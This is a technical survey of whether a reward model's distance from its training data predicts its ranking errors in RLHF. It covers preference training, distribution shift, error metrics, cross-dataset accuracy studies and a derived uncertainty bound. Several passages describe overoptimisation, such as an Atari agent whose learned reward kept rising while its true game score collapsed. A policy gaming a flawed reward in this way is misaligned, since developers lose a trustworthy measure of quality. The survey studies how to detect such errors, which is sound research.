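# Does distance from the training data predict reward-model error?

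## What would it mean for distance to predict a reward model's errors?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response's quality. Developers of language models use these ratings in place of human judgement, which is too expensive to collect for every output. They do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. People compare some responses, the reward model learns from their comparisons to score new responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

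A reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything people compared to create its training data. If researchers can measure how far an output lies from that data, the distance might show where the reward model ranks outputs wrongly. Testing this takes care because "predicts errors" can mean several things, and the literature often fails to distinguish them.

### How developers train a reward model

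A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked about the president of South Africa. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

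Few people could put a reliable number on either answer, so the reward model has to infer numbers from choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Equal rewards would give 50%.

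Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the person chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the person chose Zuma, so a surprising label changes the model much more than an expected one.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a small "head" that produces a single number, the reward. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the entries in a feature vector, the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that vector has 4,096 entries. These vectors are also a natural choice for measuring how far a new prompt and response are from the training data.

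Bradley-Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that it may not match their actual choices. People also disagree with each other. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it remains however much data one collects, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Where annotators would split evenly on a pair, the reward model will often contradict the label, and there is no reason to expect such pairs to lie far from the training data.

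### Why the scored text moves away from the training data

Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model (here called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the current policy and the starting one. Best-of-N samples N responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

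Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and so changes the text that the reward model has to score. In the standard setup, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the training pairs come from the supervised model, a policy that has only imitated example answers. Every later update takes the policy further from that model. They show that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training it on unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's outputs still gives the best fit for those outputs, which is generally not the best fit for what the policy writes later. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a known true reward, their reward model was accurate around the starting policy's samples, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true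 reward rose at first and then fell.

With best-of-N, the shift comes from selection. Each candidate is an ordinary sample from the policy, but the winner at N = 100 is the top scorer of a hundred. It may have won because it is unusually good or because the reward model scored it too high. Overoptimisation means pushing a policy towards a high learned reward until true quality stops rising or starts to fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it for both methods.

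These are cases of response shift, where the responses come from a different distribution than those in training. Prompt shift is the same kind of change in the prompts, as when users ask kinds of questions that the annotators never saw. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling.

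### The proposal to detect unfamiliar inputs

The idea of using unfamiliar inputs as a warning of reward-model error goes back at least to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), whose research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, was written largely at DeepMind. They wanted reward models that stay accurate in situations the agent has never visited, but saw no principled way to get them. In the meantime, they suggested widening the training data to cover all relevant cases, or detecting out-of-distribution inputs and deferring to a human operator. They also suggested that when the reward model is very unsure, the agent could hand over to a person or act more cautiously.

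In an experiment on Atari games, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

Leike and colleagues called ensembles of models a very strong baseline for estimating uncertainty, but thought that handling unfamiliar states reliably would take better estimates than the deep learning of 2018 could provide. Deferring to a person helps only if the flagged inputs are the ones the reward model gets wrong, a condition the proposal leaves implicit. If the flagged inputs are merely unusual, the person confirms correct rankings while the errors go unflagged.

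### What counts as an error

A ranking error is a preference pair in which the reward model scores the worse response higher. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, counts ties as errors too. Accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly.

Errors are defined on pairs of responses because a single score, such as 12.0, cannot be right or wrong on its own. Adding a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt x changes both responses' scores by the same amount, so the constant cancels in r(A) − r(B). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. In the South African example, scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5. Best-of-N would still pick the same response, and reinforcement learning would still have the same optimum, since the constant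 changes every policy's average reward equally.

Distance is measured for each response separately, but a ranking error involves two responses. To test whether distance predicts ranking errors, researchers must either combine the two distances into one number, for instance by taking the larger, or use the difference between the two feature vectors. This choice can affect the result.

### Accuracy loss, shift detection and error detection

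Three different claims can stand behind the statement that distance predicts reward-model error:

- **Accuracy loss:** the reward model's average accuracy is lower on shifted data than on familiar data.
- **Shift detection:** a score tells shifted data from familiar data.
- **Error detection:** a score tells wrongly ranked pairs from rightly ranked ones.

Accuracy loss is measured on average and involves no score. It is enough to justify collecting new comparisons, and a developer could use shift detection to decide when to collect them. Deferring case by case, as Leike and colleagues proposed, requires error detection.

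Success at shift detection does not guarantee success at error detection. Here is an invented example with ten pairs, in order of distance.

| Pair | Data | Distance | Reward model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | 1 | Right |
| 2 | Familiar | 2 | Wrong |
| 3 | Familiar | 3 | Right |
| 4 | Familiar | 4 | Wrong |
| 5 | Familiar | 5 | Right |
| 6 | Shifted | 6 | Right |
| 7 | Shifted | 7 | Wrong |
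| 8 | Shifted | 8 | Right |
| 9 | Shifted | 9 | Wrong |
| 10 | Shifted | 10 | Right |

Every shifted pair has a greater distance than every familiar one, so a cut-off between 5 and 6 detects the shift perfectly. But distance does no better than chance at finding errors. When each of the four pairs the reward model gets wrong is compared with each of the six it gets right, the wrong pair has the greater distance in 12 of the 24 comparisons.

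Accuracy in the table is 60% on both kinds of data. Suppose it were 80% on the familiar pairs and 40% on the shifted ones, with distance ordering the pairs at random within each group. If each wrong pair were compared with each right one, the wrong pair would have the greater distance in about 17 of 24 comparisons on average, or 71%. All of the improvement over chance would come from the difference between the groups. Within the shifted data, where a developer most needs help, distance would predict errors no better than chance. A study that pools familiar and shifted pairs can therefore report a respectable figure for a score that cannot pick out individual errors.

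Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect shift detector by using the true labels of which images were familiar and which were shifted, then checked how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. The most favourable test used images from classes the network had never seen, which it could only get wrong. Even then, the detector missed over 7% of the errors in more than half of the experiments, because those errors were on familiar images. With altered images of known classes, a perfect detector would also reject many correct answers. For example, one moderate brightening lowered a network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%, so rejecting every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

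Errors should be harder to predict from distance for reward models than for classifiers tested on unseen image classes. A classifier always gets an unseen class wrong because the correct label isn't among its options, but a reward model that ranks pairs at random is still right half the time. If its rankings are random on all shifted data, half the alarms from a perfect shift detector will be false, because the model ranked those pairs correctly.

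Methods for detecting distribution shift can also fail to detect it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily because nothing in training had required it to separate them, and a standard feature distance distinguished dogs from familiar images barely better than chance.

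### Distance from what?

Distance has to be measured from a reference set of examples. The obvious choice is the reward model's training data, but some studies use a policy's typical outputs instead. The two sets are nearly the same in Ackermann and colleagues' setup, because the supervised model wrote the training responses. They differ when a developer uses an existing public reward model, so an output can be typical of the policy but unlike the reward model's training data.

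The right reference can also change during training. Ackermann and colleagues periodically refit their reward model to suit the current policy. They then measure the Kullback-Leibler penalty from that policy, because the refitted model should be accurate near it.

It is also unclear where in-distribution data ends. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution, and that anyone building a test of shift detection has to draw the boundary by judgement. Two studies of distance may therefore disagree because they measured it from different starting points.

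The usual alternative is ensemble disagreement, which needs no reference set. Researchers train several reward models separately and measure the spread of their scores for the same output. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, uses the variance across ten models.

### Measures of success

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty has no ground truth. Researchers therefore have to judge an uncertainty score against a target that has one. Four measures recur in this literature.

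AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The value depends on which cases count as positive. In the table, distance has an AUROC of 1 when the positives are shifted pairs and 0.5 when they are ranking errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) call these targets the outlier label and the failure label, and complain that many researchers promise to detect failures but then test for outliers.

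Spearman correlation suits errors that have a size. It ranks examples by distance and by error, then measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for exact agreement. Researchers can use it when they have a gold reward, which is a stronger model or checkable answer that stands in for the true reward. Rewards can still shift by a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it makes sense to rank errors in the reward gap between two responses.

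Expected calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by predicted probability, takes the absolute difference in each bin between the average prediction and the share that came true, and averages these differences, weighting by bin size. If a reward model is 90% confident on a bin of pairs and right on 75% of them, the difference for that bin is 0.15. A well-calibrated model can still fail to distinguish its errors from its correct predictions. For example, a model that gives 60% confidence to every pair and is right on 60% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is no lower on the pairs it gets wrong. A raw distance must be converted into a probability before its calibration error can be computed.

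The most practical measure is accuracy on the pairs left after removing the most suspect ones. In the table, dropping the five most distant pairs leaves three right out of five, the same 60% as before. The result depends heavily on the share removed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports results on the most confident half of its samples, while Jaeger and colleagues prefer averaging the error rate over all possible cut-offs.

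Jaeger and colleagues also warn that a method that changes the underlying model also changes the errors it has to detect, and can even look better by adding errors that are easy to spot. This problem affects any comparison between distance and ensemble disagreement. Averaging several reward models changes which pairs are misranked, so unless a study uses one fixed set of rankings for both signals, it tests them on different errors.

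## How much accuracy do reward models lose on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Reward models usually rank fewer pairs of responses correctly on data unlike their training data. The drop in accuracy ranges from nothing to more than ten percentage points. It depends on whether the prompts, the responses or the annotators' standards have changed, and on how one measures it.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

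*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early measurement of this loss. It tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned on human comparisons of English summaries. To make the data unfamiliar, the researchers machine-translated the texts to be summarised (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, German or Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages.

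| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times the drop from translating the prompts. Some difference makes sense, because the two responses being compared share a prompt, so part of its effect on their scores cancels. But even random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model scored summaries largely without reference to the text they summarised. This robustness is undesirable, because a reward model that doesn't use the original text can't distinguish a faithful summary from an invented one.

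The 6.6-point drop may overstate how much accuracy the reward model itself lost, because people had compared the summaries in English. A summary they preferred for its wording could lose that advantage in machine translation.

Translation produces a shift of fixed size, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with an adjustable probability. At 25%, one sentence contained the words "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Translation had about the same effect as editing 15% of the words.

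Light edits to the responses made the reward model overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence (the probability it gave to the response it ranked higher). With heavier edits, confidence dropped quickly and caught up with accuracy. The model was better calibrated on the most scrambled summaries than on the originals.

The result for heavily edited summaries is hard to interpret because LeVine and colleagues kept each pair's original label, which they acknowledged might no longer hold once most of the words were random. If neither summary is better, any reward model will agree with the old label about half the time, and one that gives every such pair a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated. Good calibration on extreme shifts may therefore only mean that the model cannot tell two nonsensical summaries apart. The overconfidence on lightly edited summaries is better evidence,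 since most of those labels should still be correct. It is also more worrying for anyone who relies on low confidence as a warning of errors.

### A shift score computed from the rewards

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the shifts. They ruled out measuring distance from the training set because developers don't always release that data, and many users of a reward model see only its outputs. They turned instead to the energy score, a method from classification that needs nothing but those outputs. For a pair with rewards a and b, the score is

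S = −log(e^a + e^b),

and a higher value is meant to indicate a less familiar pair. Its AUROC for telling translated pairs from English ones was about 0.73 when only the responses were in another language, 0.63 when only the prompts were, and 0.77 when both were. These are modest results for a change as obvious as a switch from English to German.

Because of its formula, the energy score can wrongly mark low-quality responses as unfamiliar. In a classifier, the output for a class tends to rise as an input more closely resembles that class's training examples, so low outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar input. A reward, however, is supposed to rise with quality. Two dull but ordinary summaries should both get low rewards, and the energy score will then mark them as unfamiliar.

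For example, suppose that one pair has rewards of 2 and 1, and another has −1 and −2. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the reward model gives its preferred response the same 73% chance of winning. But the energy scores are −2.31 and 0.69, so the second pair counts as much less familiar. Rewriting the formula shows why:

S = −(a + b)/2 − log(2 cosh((a − b)/2)).

The first term is the negative of the average reward, and only the second depends on the gap between the rewards. Bradley-Terry training does not constrain the average. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the first pair gives the second pair and raises the energy score by exactly 3. An arbitrary constant shift in the rewards for one prompt could therefore make all its pairs look unfamiliar.

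The score can still detect some shifts, because translation evidently tended to lower the rewards or narrow the gaps between them. But LeVine and colleagues did not test whether the score was higher on pairs the model ranked wrongly. Translated responses were easier to detect and harder to rank than translated prompts. That pattern could arise even if the score were useless for finding errors within each group.

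They also tested the model's confidence as a shift detector, and it did worse than the energy score on scrambled text. Confidence depends only on the gap between the two rewards, which also determines the ranking. It could therefore be better than the energy score at detecting errors, but a test of shift detection can't show whether it is.

### Moving to another dataset

Later researchers mostly trained a reward model on one preference dataset and tested it on others. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used three training sets:

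- Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers
- HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic
- UltraFeedback, where the language model GPT-4 made the comparisons

They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

They also compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the kind described so far. The other kind comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy π still implies a reward for response y to prompt x,

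r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the policy before training. A response gets a high reward if training made it more likely.

Explicit reward models and DPO models were about equally accurate on familiar data, averaging 76.6% and 76.7% across three base models and three training sets. Their averages fell to 66.3% and 63.5% on unfamiliar datasets. The explicit model was more accurate than the DPO model in over 90% of the unfamiliar comparisons, against 52% of the familiar ones.

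In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained standard explicit reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested the models on those datasets and on four unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Test | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (familiar) | 73.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
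| Anthropic Harmless (familiar) | 72.3% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| RewardBench | 64.9% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 77.3% |
| RM-Bench | 62.1% | 61.1% | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | 57.6% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 40.6% | 44.0% | 47.9% | 53.9% |

Most of the unfamiliar scores are well below the familiar ones, though TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score below 50%, and accuracy on RM-Bench depends heavily on the difficulty of the pairs. The base model made little difference on the familiar tests, but on RewardBench the gap between Llama2 and Qwen2.5 was over 12 points. All four models were trained on the same comparisons, so the distance between the training text and the benchmark text was the same for each. A model's training before the preference data evidently affects its accuracy on new preferences.

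The training method mattered too. Miao and colleagues built a reward model designed to discard information irrelevant to preferences. It usually did about as well as the standard model on familiar data, but it scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher on RewardBench.

Neither of these comparisons separates unfamiliarity from difficulty. Qwen2.5 did better on RewardBench than on data similar to its training data, presumably because many RewardBench pairs are easy. The following figures from Lin and colleagues show how misleading a drop in accuracy alone can be. They are for explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google.

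| Trained on | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

The models trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF each dropped about 3 points when tested on Arena, but only the HH-RLHF model did worse there than a model trained on Arena itself. The UltraFeedback model fell from 77.7% to 74.4%, while the Arena model scored 74.1%, so the UltraFeedback model lost nothing by being unfamiliar with the data. The HH-RLHF model fell from 70.4% to 67.4%, nearly 7 points below the Arena model.

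Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the fairer comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. For each test dataset, they took the accuracy of a reward model trained on that dataset and subtracted the accuracy of a similar model trained on a different one. They used two 8-billion-parameter base models, three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and only tested transfer within each category. The average loss was 5.2 percentage points. The average for helpfulness was about 8 points, which implies about 2 for harmlessness. In one of the largest losses, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on Anthropic Helpful.

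Le and colleagues mainly studied reward models trained on labels from a weaker reward model, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. With the simplest training method, the weaker labels added only about 1.2 points to the average accuracy loss on unfamiliar datasets. Most of the loss came from moving to a new dataset and occurred even with good labels.

Distance can explain only part of even this carefully measured loss. The datasets contain different text, with preferred responses averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, but their labels also reflect different standards. People compared the responses in Anthropic's data, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's responses on several dimensions. If two groups of annotators would choose differently on the same pair, a reward model that has learned one group's standard will contradict the other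 group's label, even if that pair was in its training data. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, responses and standards all change together in their tests, so they cannot say how much each contributes.

### Changing only the responses

Response shift is the main concern when a policy trains against a fixed reward model, and a few experiments isolate it. Lin and colleagues kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 compare them under the original labelling protocol. They tested prompt shift separately by moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, with the same group of annotators. The DPO reward model did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

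The difference also appeared in policy training. After two more rounds of DPO, the policy won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 when the explicit reward model guided those rounds, and 11.1% when the other kind did.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness of DPO models to changes in wording. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models to prefer a few handwritten statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the DPO models ranked only about 2% correctly. With more realistic data, the DPO models again tended to do worse on paraphrased and translated responses. But they did as well as the explicit models or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

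The explanation lies in how one training step spreads to other responses. Suppose the model trains on a pair in which A beats B. If the internal representations stay fixed, the step changes an explicit model's reward for a new response y by an amount proportional to

h(y) · (h(A) − h(B)),

where h is the feature vector of the prompt and response. The reward for y rises if its features align more with A's than with B's, even if y and A share no words. A DPO reward also depends on the exact tokens, so raising the reward for A can lower the reward for a paraphrase of A. A paraphrase may therefore be close to the training data for an explicit model and far from it for a DPO model. This is a reason to measure distance in the features that the reward model itself uses, instead of in the text.

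The direction of a response shift matters as well. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies judges, which are language models trained to evaluate other models' answers. On DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, judges trained on weaker models' responses lost more accuracy on stronger models' responses than judges trained on stronger models' responses lost on weaker ones. Nearly all the judges lost some accuracy in the easier direction too. A distance measure that gives the same value in both directions cannot predict this difference. Developers face the harder shift, from weaker to stronger responses, as their models improve.

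However, response shift does not always make a reward model unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose reward is an estimated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge once on answers from four language models, then froze it and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. They checked 25,600 of that model's answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training, so the judge never overrated the answers on average. The reward also separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956.

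This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because the policy was small, the training was short and each question had a checkable answer. A judge that can work out whether an answer is right depends less on having seen similar answers before, but a reward model for helpfulness or tone can't check answers this way.

### Predicting the loss from the training data

The experiments above measure accuracy loss after it occurs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) offers a theory of what determines that loss, based on margin and connectivity.

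The margin of a pair of responses is the difference between their true rewards. A reward model can estimate the margin wrongly and still rank the pair correctly, as long as its error is smaller than the margin. If the true margin is 1.5 and the model estimates 0.4, its error is 1.1, but it still ranks the pair correctly. The same error would reverse the ranking of a pair with a true margin of 0.5.

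Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the judgements that matter in the test. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could have learned. They disagree about a pair to the extent that they assign it different gaps. Connectivity, written λ, is the smallest possible value of

(average squared disagreement on training pairs) / (average squared disagreement on test pairs).

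A low value means two reward functions can look almost identical on the training data but differ widely on the test data, so the training data provides little basis for choosing between them.

In an invented example, responses vary on two unrelated features, correctness and politeness. In the test pairs, the squared difference between responses averages 1 on each feature. In the training pairs, it averages 1 for correctness but only 0.01 for politeness, because the responses were nearly all equally polite. If two reward functions differ only in the weight they give to politeness, their squared disagreement will be 100 times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs, so connectivity is 0.01.

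If the true reward is among the functions the model can learn, then with high probability

accuracy ≥ P(true gap ≥ k) − C / (k²λ)

for any positive k. Here the gap ignores sign, and C shrinks with more training data and grows with the flexibility of the model. The first term is the share of test pairs with a comfortable margin. The second limits how many of them the model can still get wrong, and it grows as connectivity falls.

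Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on real data by training a linear reward head on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested every model on UltraFeedback. Another reward model served as the gold reward and supplied the labels.

| Training set | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
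| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

Neither margin nor connectivity explains the results alone. SHP had the smallest margin but did better than the two datasets with much lower connectivity. Those two datasets emphasise safety, so they cover few of the distinctions that matter for general instructions. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin, and it came first.

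Four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory variables. HH-RLHF had a larger margin than PKU-SafeRLHF and almost four times its connectivity but scored slightly lower, a difference small enough to be noise. The margins in the table are also gaps between learned rewards, while the theory is about gaps between true rewards. A reward model can have a large learned margin just because it is overconfident.

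In simulations where the true reward was known, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is consistent with the definition, which is based on the worst pair of reward functions, while the true reward may be one that the data determines well.

Connectivity is also hard to estimate because it depends on the worst case. It should equal 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's training pairs scored only about 0.0009 against its own test set. This is probably because the features have thousands of directions, and 10,000 pairs provide little information about the rarest ones. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing training sets than for bounding the error of any one reward model.

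## Why should distance from the training data limit the error?

Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity describes a whole test set, so a developer who needs to decide which of two outputs to check needs a distance for each response or pair instead. Most definitions of distance only measure how unusual the features look, but one can be derived from how reward models learn. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this distance limits the error in the predicted difference in reward between two responses. The derivation also shows which errors the distance will miss.

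### Four distances

The first three distances in the table apply to a single feature vector h, and the fourth applies to a pair of responses.

| Distance | Formula | Small when |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to the centroid | 1 − (h · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) | h points in nearly the same direction as the average c |
| Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour | ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖ | at least k reference examples lie close to h |
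| Mahalanobis distance | √((h − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c)) | h differs from c only in ways that are common in the reference set |
| Information-weighted distance | √(dᵀ M⁻¹ d) | the training comparisons tested differences like d |

Here c is the average feature vector (centroid) of the reference set, and h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference vector to h. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the reference vectors vary in each direction, and ‖v‖ is the length of v.

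A centroid can be a poor summary of the reference set. If half the set is poetry and half is computer code, the average lies between them, and an odd mixture of the two may be closer to it than any real poem. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem but requires storing and searching the reference set.

Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the reference vectors vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A response 10 units from the average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 10 if it lies in the second.

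These three distances do not depend on the comparisons between reference responses. They also depend little on the amount of evidence. Copying every reference example ten times leaves the centroid and the covariance unchanged, whereas ten times as many comparisons should make a reward model more reliable. Information-weighted distance depends on the comparisons and shrinks as they accumulate.

### Deriving the information-weighted distance

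Suppose the reward is w · h, where the features h are fixed and training adjusts only the weights w. For responses A and B, let d = h(A) − h(B). The reward gap is then w · d, and the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred to B is σ(w · d). As Liu and colleagues point out, this makes reward learning a logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on feature differences.

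A comparison provides information only about features on which the two responses differ, as in the earlier example of equally polite responses. It also provides less information when the outcome is predictable. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player's ability.

Both effects appear in the curvature of the training penalty, which is how sharply −log σ(w · d) bends as the weights change. Differentiating the penalty twice gives the matrix

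p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that A wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so one even comparison supplies as much information as 25 lopsided ones with the same feature difference. Adding up the training pairs gives

M = τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ.

The term τI, where I is the identity matrix, represents the assumption, made before seeing any data, that the weights are probably near zero, with variance 1/τ in every direction.

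With enough comparisons, the plausible weights form a roughly Gaussian cloud around the fitted weights, with covariance M⁻¹. A new pair with feature difference d has the reward gap w · d, and the variance of that gap across the cloud is dᵀM⁻¹d. Its standard deviation is the information-weighted distance,

u(d) = √(dᵀ M⁻¹ d).

This distance is in the same units as the reward. A direction that no comparison has tested keeps its full initial uncertainty.

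Shen and colleagues used the same information matrix to choose which pairs people should label next. One of their rules selects the batch that maximises the determinant of the matrix, which favours pairs whose feature differences vary and whose two responses the model scores almost equally. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models. Two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the last layer's features, gave the best and most stable results. This supports the idea that M measures what a reward model has yet to learn. It is only indirect evidence that M can detect errors, because a label can teach the model a lot even when the model already ranks that pair correctly.

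### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has two features, quality and length, with τ = 1 and p(1 − p) = 0.25 for every training pair. In 100 of the pairs, the responses differ by (1, 0), which is one unit of quality and none of length. In another 4, they differ by (0, 1). The entry of M for quality is 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, and the entry for length is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so M is diag(26, 2).

| New pair's difference | Calculation | Uncertainty |
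|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/√26 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 1/√2 | 0.71 |
| (0, 3) | 3/√2 | 2.12 |

The last pair is three times as uncertain as the one above it because any mistake in the weight on length counts three times.

But the pair (0, 3) is no more likely to be ranked wrongly than (0, 1). Suppose the fitted weight on length is 0.5, so the predicted gap is 0.5 for (0, 1) and 1.5 for (0, 3). Both gaps are 0.71 standard deviations from zero, so each has a 24% chance that the true gap has the opposite sign. If the weight on quality is also 0.5, the chance for (1, 0) is only about 0.5%. The theory therefore implies that the best signal of a ranking error is the predicted gap divided by u(d), rather than the distance alone, which measures how far off the predicted gap might be.

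Now suppose that quality and length always move together, so that all 100 training pairs differ by (1, 1). Then

M = [26, 25; 25, 26],

with a semicolon between the rows. A new pair that differs by (1, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.20. One that differs by (1, −1), where the better response is shorter, has an uncertainty of 1.41. The comparisons determine the sum of the two weights but provide no information about the difference between them, so a model that rewards only length fits as well as one that rewards only quality. Distance gives a warning on exactly the pairs where those two models would disagree. It does so even though one-unit differences in quality and in length were both common in training.

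This warning requires a representation that keeps both features. If the representation keeps only their sum, (1, 1) becomes 2 and (1, −1) becomes 0. The distance between the two responses in the second pair is then zero, however little data there is, and the reward model must give them equal scores.

### The confidence bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version of this result for a finite number of comparisons. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of m known features, which stay fixed during training. Feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors have length at most B, so no reward gap exceeds 2LB.

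For n training pairs, let

S = ρI + (1/n) Σ dᵢ dᵢᵀ,

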